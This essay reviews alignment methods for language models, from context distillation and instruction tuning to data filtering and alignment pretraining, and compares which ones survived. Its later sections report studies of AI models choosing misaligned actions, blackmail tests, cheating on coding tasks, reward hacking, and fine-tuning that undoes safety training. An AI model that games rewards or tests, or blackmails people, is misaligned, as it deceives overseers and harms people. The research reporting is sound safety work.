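In practice, the researchers departed from the formula by using the prompted 52-billion-parameter model as the teacher for every size and storing its probabilities for only the 50 most likely tokens at each position. Because the smaller models learned from a more capable model as well as from the prompt, their results do not show how well a small model could learn from its own prompted behavior.

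### Instruction tuning and the 8-billion-parameter model

Instruction tuning trains a model to respond to requests in general, whereas a prompt relies on abilities the base model already has. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten templates for each that turn an entry into an instruction, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

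"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions or only to do the tasks it was tuned on. The datasets were sorted into 12 groups, and one whole group at a time was left out of tuning. The model tested on translation, for example, had seen no translation tasks during tuning. With no worked examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Models tuned on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse. Tuning helped less on tasks where an instruction adds little. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly involve finishing a sentence or paragraph.

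Wei and colleagues also tested instruction tuning on models of five sizes. It clearly improved performance on new tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity and leave none for following new instructions. A laboratory with no model larger than 8 billion parameters could reasonably have dropped the method.

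### Why small models gained a year later

The result did not hold up as a rule about size. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported that much the same training improved models with 3 and 11 billion parameters. In 2022, Google applied a new version of its recipe, with 1,836 tasks, to the T5 and PaLM model families, producing Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) lists the tuned models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was not part of the tuning data. Guessing scores about 25 per cent.

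| Model | Parameters | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 80 million | 26.7% | 28.7% |
| T5 | 250 million | 25.7% | 35.6% |
| T5 | 780 million | 25.1% | 44.7% |
| T5 | 3 billion | 25.3% | 50.3% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 24.3% | 49.3% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 71.3% | 73.5% |

Every model improved, and the two largest gained less than most of the small ones. The small models were already scoring near chance, so the test could hardly have shown harm to them. But at 8 billion parameters, the size at which FLAN had failed, the score rose from 24 to 49 per cent, a gain far too large to dismiss.

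The capacity explanation now looks weak. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned T5 models of five sizes on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. Only the smallest model stopped improving on MMLU before reaching all 1,836. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, a model with 250 million should not have kept benefiting from hundreds more.

Another possible cause is the type of model. T5 and the models in the 2021 follow-up read the input with one part of the network and write the output with another, and they were first trained to fill in gaps in text. FLAN, like GPT-3, uses a single network first trained to predict the next token. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, compared the two types after the same instruction tuning. A GPT-style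 model with 4.8 billion parameters rose from 42.4 to 51.4 per cent on new tasks, and the T5-style model reached 60.6. The type of model therefore affects how much tuning helps, but it does not explain why tuning would do harm, because this GPT-style model improved, as did the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which is also GPT-style.

The instruction-tuning recipe itself had improved a great deal. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on the 2021 FLAN data and on the 2022 collection. Without worked examples in the prompt, its MMLU score rose from 41.4 per cent with the old data to 50.3 with the new. With worked examples, it rose from 34.8 to 52.4. Two simple changes contributed much of this gain. One was to reverse some tasks, for instance by giving the model an answer and asking for the question. Without the reversed tasks, the score of 50.3 fell to 41.7. The other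 was to include worked examples in some of the training prompts. Without them, the score of 52.4 fell to 38.7.

Even so, this model still scored well above chance when trained on the old data, so the data alone probably did not cause FLAN's losses either. The tests also differed, and FLAN's comparison of model sizes included the kind of commonsense tasks that instructions help least. Training settings may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, significantly improved performance on new tasks. None of these studies retrained FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model with the new recipe, so the cause remains uncertain.

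FLAN's experiments across model sizes showed that its instruction tuning recipe harmed the small models tested, which does not establish that instruction tuning harms small models in general. Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF makes small models less capable may also be specific to their recipe and models.

Instruction tuning survived scaling. Developers still fine-tune models on instructions paired with good answers, though many of the answers now come from other models or from rejection sampling instead of academic datasets.

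### System prompts and written rules

Prompting also remains in use. Developers who build a product on a language model usually start with a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message. It typically contains instructions, whereas the 2021 prompt contained only examples to continue. The developer's instructions can conflict with the user's, so the model needs an order of priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec document as a "formal framework for model behavior". One update to the document put OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

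Researchers have continued to study context distillation. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used it to teach models abstract statements, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They predicted that it would become more useful as models got better at learning from prompts. *RoDeL*, a new version, came out in November 2026. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses context distillation as its baseline and reports that its method absorbs new text faster and with less memory.

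The main technical change concerns whose text the model learns from. In 2021 the model in training saw only text from a fixed collection, so it never practised on its own sentences. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), it writes an answer without the prompt, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher that has the prompt. The divergence now averages over the student's own answers:

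KL( p_student(y|x), p_teacher(y|x,C) )

On-policy distillation corrects the mistakes the student actually makes but, like the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning, does little to preserve variety. *When Context Returns* (2026) applies it to system prompts that a program has optimized for each model and task.

The same idea can teach a model a rulebook that is too long to include in every conversation. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, a model receives a request with the relevant safety policies and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters these responses, and a second model then trains on them without seeing the policies (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026). *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes the first step as context distillation,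 followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, the second model learns from complete written responses rather than by matching the first model's probabilities token by token.

Other researchers have built an open version. *STAR-1* (2025) drew on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write rules for eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then produced reasoning and answers under these rules. The final training set contained only about a thousand examples.

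Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution and published a new version in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026, Bloomberg) reports that the company uses it to generate training data and rank responses. The ranking continues the AI feedback step of constitutional AI. Claude also writes training data meant to help it learn and understand the constitution, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. This resembles context distillation in purpose, since the model is meant to act on a text it no longer needs to see. The published descriptions do not show whether Anthropic still uses the 2021 loss. Context distillation therefore counts as kept in part, because developers still turn prompted behavior into trained behavior, but the methods they have described mostly use written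 responses.

### The limits predicted in 2021

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompt can only bring out some mixture of what the training text already contains, so the model would never do better than the people it imitates. Later practice mostly supports this view. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt, and developers now use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and code. Neither is a direct test of whether prompting has this limit, but developers who could train a model did not rely on prompting alone.

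They also suspected that prompts might work less well on models trained in other ways, such as with reinforcement learning. This was mostly wrong, and there was already some evidence against it from FLAN. Wei and colleagues tried prompt tuning, which learns a short sequence of numbers to put before the input in place of words. It worked better on FLAN than on the base model, often by more than 10 per cent when only 32 training examples were available. InstructGPT then made ordinary written requests more effective too. The invented transcript did become unnecessary, though, because a trained model can be told directly what to do.

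Their most specific worry was about honesty. A model that imitates an honest assistant may sound honest but be wrong about itself, for example by implying that it can book a flight. Invented conversations can't show a model what it is able to do. A modern system prompt can prevent the flight error by listing the model's tools, but it can't identify which of the model's beliefs are wrong. The prediction was right about prompting but perhaps too hopeful about the alternatives, since even GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's tests of honesty.

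## Control codes, penalties and filtered training data

Instruction tuning and context distillation both start from a finished base model. Some researchers instead tried to change what the base model learned, by labelling its training text, penalizing some of its predictions or leaving out some documents. Most early versions fell out of use, largely because fine-tuning a finished model was much easier. Researchers returned to these ideas once it became clear how easily further fine-tuning can undo safety training.

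### Labels that name the source

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research trained a 1.63-billion-parameter language model whose style and topic could be controlled with a label called a control code. They put a code in front of every sequence in the 140 gigabytes of training text. The main codes named the text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learned p(x|c), the probability of text x given code c, by ordinary next-token prediction. PPLM and GeDi approximate a distribution of this kind while they generate text, whereas CTRL stores it in the weights and needs no second model.

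Given the opening "A knife", CTRL wrote a horror scene if the code for horror came first and a four-star product review if the code for reviews did. Users could combine codes, for example to ask for a review with a particular rating. Many web pages in the training data began with their addresses, so users could also influence the period a text was about by starting with an invented address that contained a date.

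CTRL's main weakness was that Keskar and colleagues had to choose its roughly 50 codes before training. When Dathathri and colleagues used CTRL as a baseline for PPLM, they found matching codes for only five of their seven topics, and none for space or the military. Adding a code meant more training, and the original run had taken about two weeks on 256 processor cores. The codes also described where a text came from, which is a poor guide to whether it is accurate or kind. Instruction-tuned models take requests in ordinary words, so CTRL's fixed list counts as displaced. Later work used labels in training text again, but with a different meaning.

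### A loss for unwanted tokens

CTRL also had a rule against repetition: the program divided the logit of any token it had already used by about 1.2. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that changes to decoding leave the real fault in place, which is that the model's probabilities are wrong. Standard training only raises the probability of the correct next token. They added a second term that lowers the probability of chosen bad tokens:

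loss = −log p(xₜ) − α · [sum over c in C of log(1 − p(c))]

Here xₜ is the correct token, C is the set of bad tokens and α sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce repetition, the method puts every earlier token of the text in C except the correct next one. If the correct token has a probability of 0.3 and an earlier token has 0.5, then with α = 1 the first term is 1.20 and the earlier token adds a penalty of 0.69. If the earlier token's probability falls to 0.1, its penalty falls to 0.11.

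The penalty only specifies what the model should avoid. When α = 1 and a single bad token has more than half the probability, an update raises the logits of all other tokens, including absurd ones. The model has to learn from the first term which of them make sense.

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They then trained it for 1,500 more updates in which it also wrote 100-token continuations, and the loss penalized tokens in repeated phrases. The table shows the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that were repeats. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, and beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one.

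| Training | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| Penalty on earlier tokens | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Penalty on earlier tokens, then on repeated phrases | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Unlikelihood training raised perplexity only from 25.6 to 26.7, and crowdworkers preferred the final unlikelihood model to the standard one 82 per cent of the time when both used beam search. They preferred the unlikelihood model to nucleus sampling only 59 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it 83 per cent of the time. Nucleus sampling also needs no training. Unlikelihood training counts as displaced, though DPO shares the idea of lowering the probability of unwanted text.

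### Removing documents that invite a slogan

One way to stop a model from learning hate speech is to delete it from the training data, but lists of banned words miss politely written propaganda and wrongly remove history lessons. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used a language model to identify harmful documents. At Cohere, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered text and wrote trigger phrases, short slogans typical of the racist or nationalist writing they wanted to remove. For each document d and trigger phrase t, they computed log p(t|d), which measures how likely the phrase is to follow the opening of the document. They deleted every document whose highest score was above −4. They had already used a word list to remove slurs and explicit text, and the final dataset was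 3.7 per cent smaller than the original.

Eleven of their colleagues read samples of the documents that the method proposed to remove and of those it proposed to keep. They judged 9.4 per cent of the proposed removals harmful, compared with 0.7 per cent of the documents to be kept. But 83 per cent of the proposed removals were harmless, and another 6 per cent explained or opposed hateful views. At those rates, a filter that deletes 3.7 per cent of documents leaves nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones in place.

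Ngo and colleagues then trained models with 355 million parameters. Those trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text, as measured by Perspective API, than those trained on unfiltered data or on data filtered only by the word list. The model trained on unfiltered data still did best on two standard language tests. Scorers with 128 and 355 million parameters did not reliably find text related to the slogans, so a developer had to train a larger model on the harmful text before training another model without it.

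### Eighty careful answers

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI kept GPT-3's original training data unchanged and fine-tuned the model on 80 questions with carefully written answers. They chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, terrorism and injustice, and wrote a position on each. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and ten covered subjects the model had handled badly. One of the ten asked what makes a person beautiful, and the answer explained that standards differ between people and cultures. The answers ran from 40 to 340 words each, so they totaled at most about 27,000 words.

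They fine-tuned models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. As a control, they fine-tuned each size on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to see whether good prose alone would help. Three people rated every answer to new questions on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written positions.

Fine-tuning on the 80 texts improved the ratings at every size, and most in the largest models. The toxicity scores suggest that this was an effect of the fine-tuning, and not just of larger models writing better answers. The 175-billion-parameter model had the highest average toxicity before fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards, with the control models in between. Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled one in the training set, so the model had evidently not just memorized answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on similar text from its original training.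 The alignment tax was small, with the largest model staying within one percentage point of its earlier score on 12 of 18 standard tests.

PALMS largely replaced one bias with another. When completing sentences about Muslims, the largest original model most often used a word associated with Islamism, while the fine-tuned one most often used "heterosexual". The results also come from a single set of values, written with United States and international law in mind. PALMS still counts as a technique that survived, because fine-tuning on a few well-chosen answers is now part of ordinary instruction tuning.

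### Why fine-tuning won

Solaiman and Dennison did not train a model from scratch because different uses call for different behavior, and training a new large model for each is impractical. It is also hard to find enough text to train a whole model and ensure that all of it reflects the desired values. Ngo and colleagues were also concerned about cost, so they tried a variant of their method that fine-tuned an existing model on the filtered data. That reduced toxicity too, which weakened the case for retraining.

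Mistakes are also easier to fix after pretraining. A developer who discovers that a filter deleted the wrong documents has to repeat the full training run, but a writer can replace one badly written answer out of 80 the same day.

Few people could pretrain a competitive model. CTRL, likelihood filtering and PALMS came from Salesforce, Cohere and OpenAI respectively, while PPLM, FUDGE and DExperts steered models that someone else had trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists computing power, large datasets and access to the training process as requirements for data curation but not for prompting or output filters.

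This does not mean the methods had failed, and crude filtering never stopped. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity. The more ambitious idea of using the training data to determine how a model behaves went unused.

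### Marking bad text as bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, brought the early methods together in one experiment. (Tomasz Korbak was also the first author of the 2022 paper on RLHF as Bayesian inference.) They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. The three aims were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data, and the researchers compared five ways of using the ratings:

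- filtering, which drops documents with low average scores
- unlikelihood training on the low-scoring passages
- two methods from reinforcement learning that give high-scoring passages more weight
- conditional training, which puts one special token before good passages and another before bad ones

Conditional training works like CTRL, but with two control codes that mark quality instead of source. The model still trains on the bad text, but learns to associate it with the "bad" token. Generation then starts with the "good" token. By Bayes' rule, the result is the tilted distribution, proportional to p(x) · p(good|x), learned during training instead of computed at every generation step.

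Conditional training gave the best overall balance between good behavior and ability. It lowered the average toxicity score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with standard training. Filtering was a strong second and beat conditional training on Python style, but it reduced ability the most on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity well but did little on the other two tasks. It was the most resistant when another model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic text.

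Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the marking had to start at the beginning of training. On personal information, the final score was 0.0013 when they marked the text throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway and 0.0023 when they marked only the last tenth. Fine-tuning usually takes up much less than a tenth of training. So learning bad habits and then unlearning them was worse than never acquiring them, at least in this setting. But the models were tiny, and the scorers that marked the training data also graded the results. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because they could not get competitive results, so the experiment doesn't show how the method compares with RLHF as OpenAI or Anthropic practised it. Korbak and colleagues point to one larger application, Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity after adding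 control tokens to only a fraction of the training data.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A classifier rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote moderately unsafe passages to explain the harm, and turned the worst into moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. After pretraining and the usual instruction and safety tuning, every version refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics and repeated the harmful requests.

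| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

The complete system also scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model generates text, the system looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations that the tag is most likely to follow, which is similar to weighted decoding but stricter. The complete system reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 8.4 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when the tag was added only during fine-tuning.

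The second row of the table shows a problem with filtering, since removing all the unsafe text made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without any harmful material does not learn how to respond to it.

### Knowledge the model never had

A few months later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got excellent results from filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models whose weights anyone can download to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Such models cannot rely on a separate safety classifier, and earlier attempts to build resistance into finished models failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

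The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The data filter had two stages, like the probe and classifier that Anthropic later used on conversations. A list of technical terms let more than 90 per cent of documents through, and a small classifier checked the rest. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the total.

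The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they judged each answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. That is still not much fine-tuning for an attacker with money. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the real obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

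Filtering dangerous material out of the training data does not stop a model from using that material when it appears in the prompt. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous subjects prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

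O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities to explain why filtering worked here and backfired for Maini and colleagues. Precise facts about a virus appear in few documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot easily work the facts out. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no rare information, so a model can pick up the tendency almost anywhere in its training data, and examples of bad behavior may help it learn what to avoid. They offer this as speculation, but they also tested filtered models from the safety pretraining project and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors.

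Filtering may remove more useful training data as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) found that large, well-trained models benefit even from text that developers normally discard as poor. They studied filtering for quality, and a filter for dangerous biology discards much less, but it still removes some training data. For models whose weights stay private, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests training two versions, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Anthropic separated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a similar way, but it used classifiers and so did not need a second training run.

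Developers filter their training data but disclose little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data without giving precise details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training and adding separate safety training afterwards. Filters aimed at individual harms are still only planned. Filtering has therefore survived in part, with classifiers and word lists replacing the slogans that Ngo and colleagues used.

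### Stories about well-behaved AI

The training data of a modern model also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or escape their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way. They used the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained three others. They removed nearly all discussion of AI from the first model's data. To the data for each of the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a serious choice. The AI takes the bad option in one model's documents and the good option in the other's. The documents took forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots.

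In each question, the model played an AI assistant and chose between two actions. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions, while the second set came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of the process.

| Training data | Covered scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
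| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The share of misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent, which is only about chance when there are two options, and it did not rise on new scenarios.

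The benefit lasted through instruction tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, but most of the effect appeared when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1 per cent of base training. A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing base model, which removes much of the old objection about retraining.

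*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reaches a different conclusion about timing. It found the best results when safety data was introduced at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. However, it tested how well models resist harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, which is harder than choosing the better of two given answers.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026, first author Korbak) tested the documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. The researchers added 340 million tokens of them in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. One copy of the model was trained on documents about aligned AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics,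 coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On the original study's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. That order did not hold on the other tests. In realistic chat tests, the two models trained on text about AI usually scored about the same as each other, and as well as or better than the third. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of difficult moral tradeoffs. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

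The two studies agree on the questions they share but differ on how far the effect extends. The amount of text is unlikely to explain this difference, since the smaller models had responded to about 500 million tokens added late. The long reinforcement learning is a more likely explanation, because Tice and colleagues used none. OpenAI also suggests that training on either kind of text about misalignment may make the subject more salient, which would explain why the bad examples sometimes helped. The researchers call their findings preliminary and tried only one kind of document.

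Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model says and how it later develops. Models that learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks can become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny added midtraining documents that presented such exploits as acceptable, hoping that a model that saw nothing wrong with them would not misbehave elsewhere. The models described the exploits favorably but still became broadly misaligned. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that exploits were acceptable did prevent the broad misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can give a model new associations but does not easily replace existing ones.

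Other results are more favorable. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a study in which documents about a model's constitution improved its behavior as an agent, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. In another study, the benefit weakened when models had to resist active pressure. Researchers have clearly revived the method of shaping behavior through training documents, but whether its effects outlast a commercial model's long post-training seems to depend on the documents, the training that follows and the test.

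## What the surviving techniques had in common

Thirteen techniques from 2019 to 2022 have histories clear enough to compare. Seven survived at least in part, and six were replaced. The table shows compute relative to plain generation.

| Technique | Size first tested | Claim | Extra cost per answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 345 million | Gradients steer topic and tone without retraining | About 50 times the time | Displaced |
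| GeDi | 1.5 billion, with a 345-million guide | Better control than PPLM, 30 times faster | About 60% more time | Displaced |
| FUDGE | 345 million | Control using only the logits | A small classifier on 200 candidates per token | Displaced |
| DExperts | 774 million | Less toxic text from little training data | Two more models | Displaced |
| CTRL | 1.63 billion | Codes set style and topic | Almost none | Displaced |
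| Unlikelihood training | A 16-layer model | Less repetition | None | Displaced |
| Safety classifiers | 2.7 billion | Fewer offensive replies | A smaller model reads each message | Kept |
| Best-of-n | 345 million, as PPLM's ranking step | Better answers without training | n times the computation | Kept |
| RLHF | 774 million | People can teach a goal by choosing between texts | None | Kept in part |
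| Context distillation | 13 million to 52 billion | A prompt's effect without the prompt | None | Kept in part |
| Instruction tuning | 422 million to 137 billion | Models follow instructions for new tasks | None | Kept |
| PALMS | 125 million to 175 billion | Eighty written answers change behavior | None | Kept |
| Filtering training data | 355 million | Less toxic text from the start | None | Kept in part |

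### Winning on GPT-2

The sentiment tests that Dathathri and colleagues ran in 2019 to evaluate PPLM were an almost exactly wrong guide to which techniques would survive, although comparing candidates on a small model was then the obvious way to find the best one. People judged 76.7 per cent of CTRL's passages to have the right sentiment, against 70 per cent of PPLM's in the same comparison, though PPLM led by 56 to 50 on topics. Choosing the best of ten ordinary GPT-2 samples did much worse, and the model tuned by reinforcement learning came last, yet these two methods became standard practice and the two leaders did not. A low score didn't predict survival either, since a simple form of weighted decoding scored 18.9 and did not catch on.

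The later comparisons were no better a guide to which techniques would survive. GeDi and FUDGE both beat PPLM, and DExperts beat GeDi, but all four fell out of use for their original purpose. I see no reason to doubt the results, but they ranked tools for making GPT-2 cheerful or polite, and a few years later hardly anyone needed a separate tool for that. InstructGPT's win over a carefully prompted GPT-3 was more informative because the test used requests from actual customers.

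### Costs that moved

Doing the extra computation once, during training, looks like an advantage. Of the seven techniques that add little or no computation to each answer, five survived, compared with two of the six that add more.

CTRL is an exception to the rule that techniques survived if they added little compute per answer. It took two weeks to train, and its control codes then added almost no compute, but ordinary requests still replaced them. Best-of-n is a more instructive exception. At n = 64 it uses more compute per answer than PPLM did, so by the same rule it should have been among the first techniques dropped. It survived because developers moved the extra compute into training, generating the samples once and training on the best ones. Safety classifiers also came to need less compute once a probe could screen most of the traffic.

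The computing time a technique needs per answer depends partly on how people use it. A developer could have used PPLM to generate a few thousand steered passages, at fifty times the usual computing time, and then fine-tuned a model on them. But a prompt produces such passages in far less time, and context distillation trains a model on prompted output. PPLM's running time was a problem, but fixing it would probably not have kept the method in use.

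Best-of-n also needed a better scorer. Ashok and Póczos tested its old form on Mistral Instruct by generating a wide range of candidates and keeping the one an attribute classifier rated highest, regardless of fluency. Raters gave the results 6.56 out of 10 for avoiding toxicity, well below both FUDGE and simply asking the model. Selecting with a single-attribute classifier was therefore about as obsolete as the rest of the 2019 toolkit. The surviving version uses a scorer that judges whether an answer is good or correct.

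### One attribute or any instruction

The best predictor of survival is whether a single trained model or scorer could handle almost any request. RLHF, best-of-n with a general reward model, context distillation, instruction tuning and PALMS all meet this criterion, and all five survived. Of the eight narrower techniques, only safety classifiers and data filtering survived. Both can restrict uncooperative users, which a polite request can't do.

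GeDi was only partly a narrow technique. Krause and colleagues trained a guide model on four topics and found that it could steer text towards new ones given only a keyword. This fell short of following instructions, but it went beyond controlling a single attribute. CTRL also had codes for question answering and translation as well as style.

Weighted decoding usually needs a classifier, and a classifier needs a labelled dataset, which is why so many papers studied sentiment and toxicity. Ashok and Póczos removed this limit by having a language model produce the labels. The model they want to steer writes some text, a second model (or the same one) scores it against a plain-language description, and the scores become training data for the classifier. This let them test any quality they could describe in a sentence, such as sensationalism or excitement. A plain request still beat FUDGE on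 both, though only barely on sensationalism.

A technique could therefore express anything and still not survive. If a language model understands a description well enough to label data with it, a developer might as well put the description in the prompt.

### Size and the model's own understanding

A benefit that grows with model size may well be a strong predictor of survival, but these cases can hardly test that. The helpful-assistant prompt, RLHF and PALMS all helped larger models more. Bai and colleagues expect that fine-tuning itself is part of the reason, since other researchers had found that larger models learn more effectively from it and forget less of what they already know. Instruction tuning fits this pattern less well, because although it harmed small models in the first FLAN experiments, some small models gained more than the largest one with the later recipe.

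None of the six displaced techniques has been tested across a series of model sizes from GPT-2 to something like GPT-3, so nobody knows whether their benefits grew, shrank or stayed level with scale. The existing evidence suggests they kept working on larger models. Yang and Klein developed FUDGE on a version of GPT-2 about one-twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model. Although better methods were available by the time of the Mistral test, FUDGE still raised that model's rating for avoiding toxicity from 6.48 to 7.38 with no loss of fluency.

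Most of the surviving techniques drew on the model's own understanding rather than on a small external model, but this does not fully separate them from the techniques that disappeared. Prompting and RLHF fit the pattern. Ziegler and colleagues built the RLHF reward model from the language model on the grounds that judging text requires understanding it. GeDi, which did not survive, also fits, because its guide was a small external model that had learned about tone from film reviews. PPLM is an exception. It did not survive either, yet its sentiment classifier is a single layer that reads GPT-2's own activations, so nearly all of the understanding is GPT-2's. The classifiers that guard commercial models are another exception, since they are still in use and are often much smaller than the models they guard.

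The predictor could be revised to say that a small model may score a large model's text but shouldn't select its tokens. A filter only has to detect bad answers, while GeDi's guide influences every token. The revised predictor fits most of the table, including InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than the largest model it was used to train. However, the revision was based on the table, so the table can't confirm it.

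### Sound practice that predicted little

At least in the two best-known cases, the technique that was evaluated more carefully was the one that did not survive. Dathathri and colleagues judged PPLM by something other than the classifier that steered it, which is good science, but prompting displaced it anyway. Ziegler and colleagues used the same pool of labelers to train and grade their models, which they themselves called "perilous", and RLHF survived. A careful evaluation shows whether a method achieves its aim, but not whether people will still have that aim in five years.

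Comparison with plain prompting is a better predictor of which techniques survived, but mostly because of when the papers came out. Researchers steering GPT-2 had no useful prompt to compare against. By 2022 researchers had one, and InstructGPT did better than prompting. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred their RLHF models to a context-distilled model, which they describe as close to simple prompting. Weighted decoding lost to prompting when the two were compared in 2024. Beating prompting was therefore evidence for a technique, but the lack of a comparison in 2019 meant very little, because that year's RLHF work on cheerful writing lacked one too.

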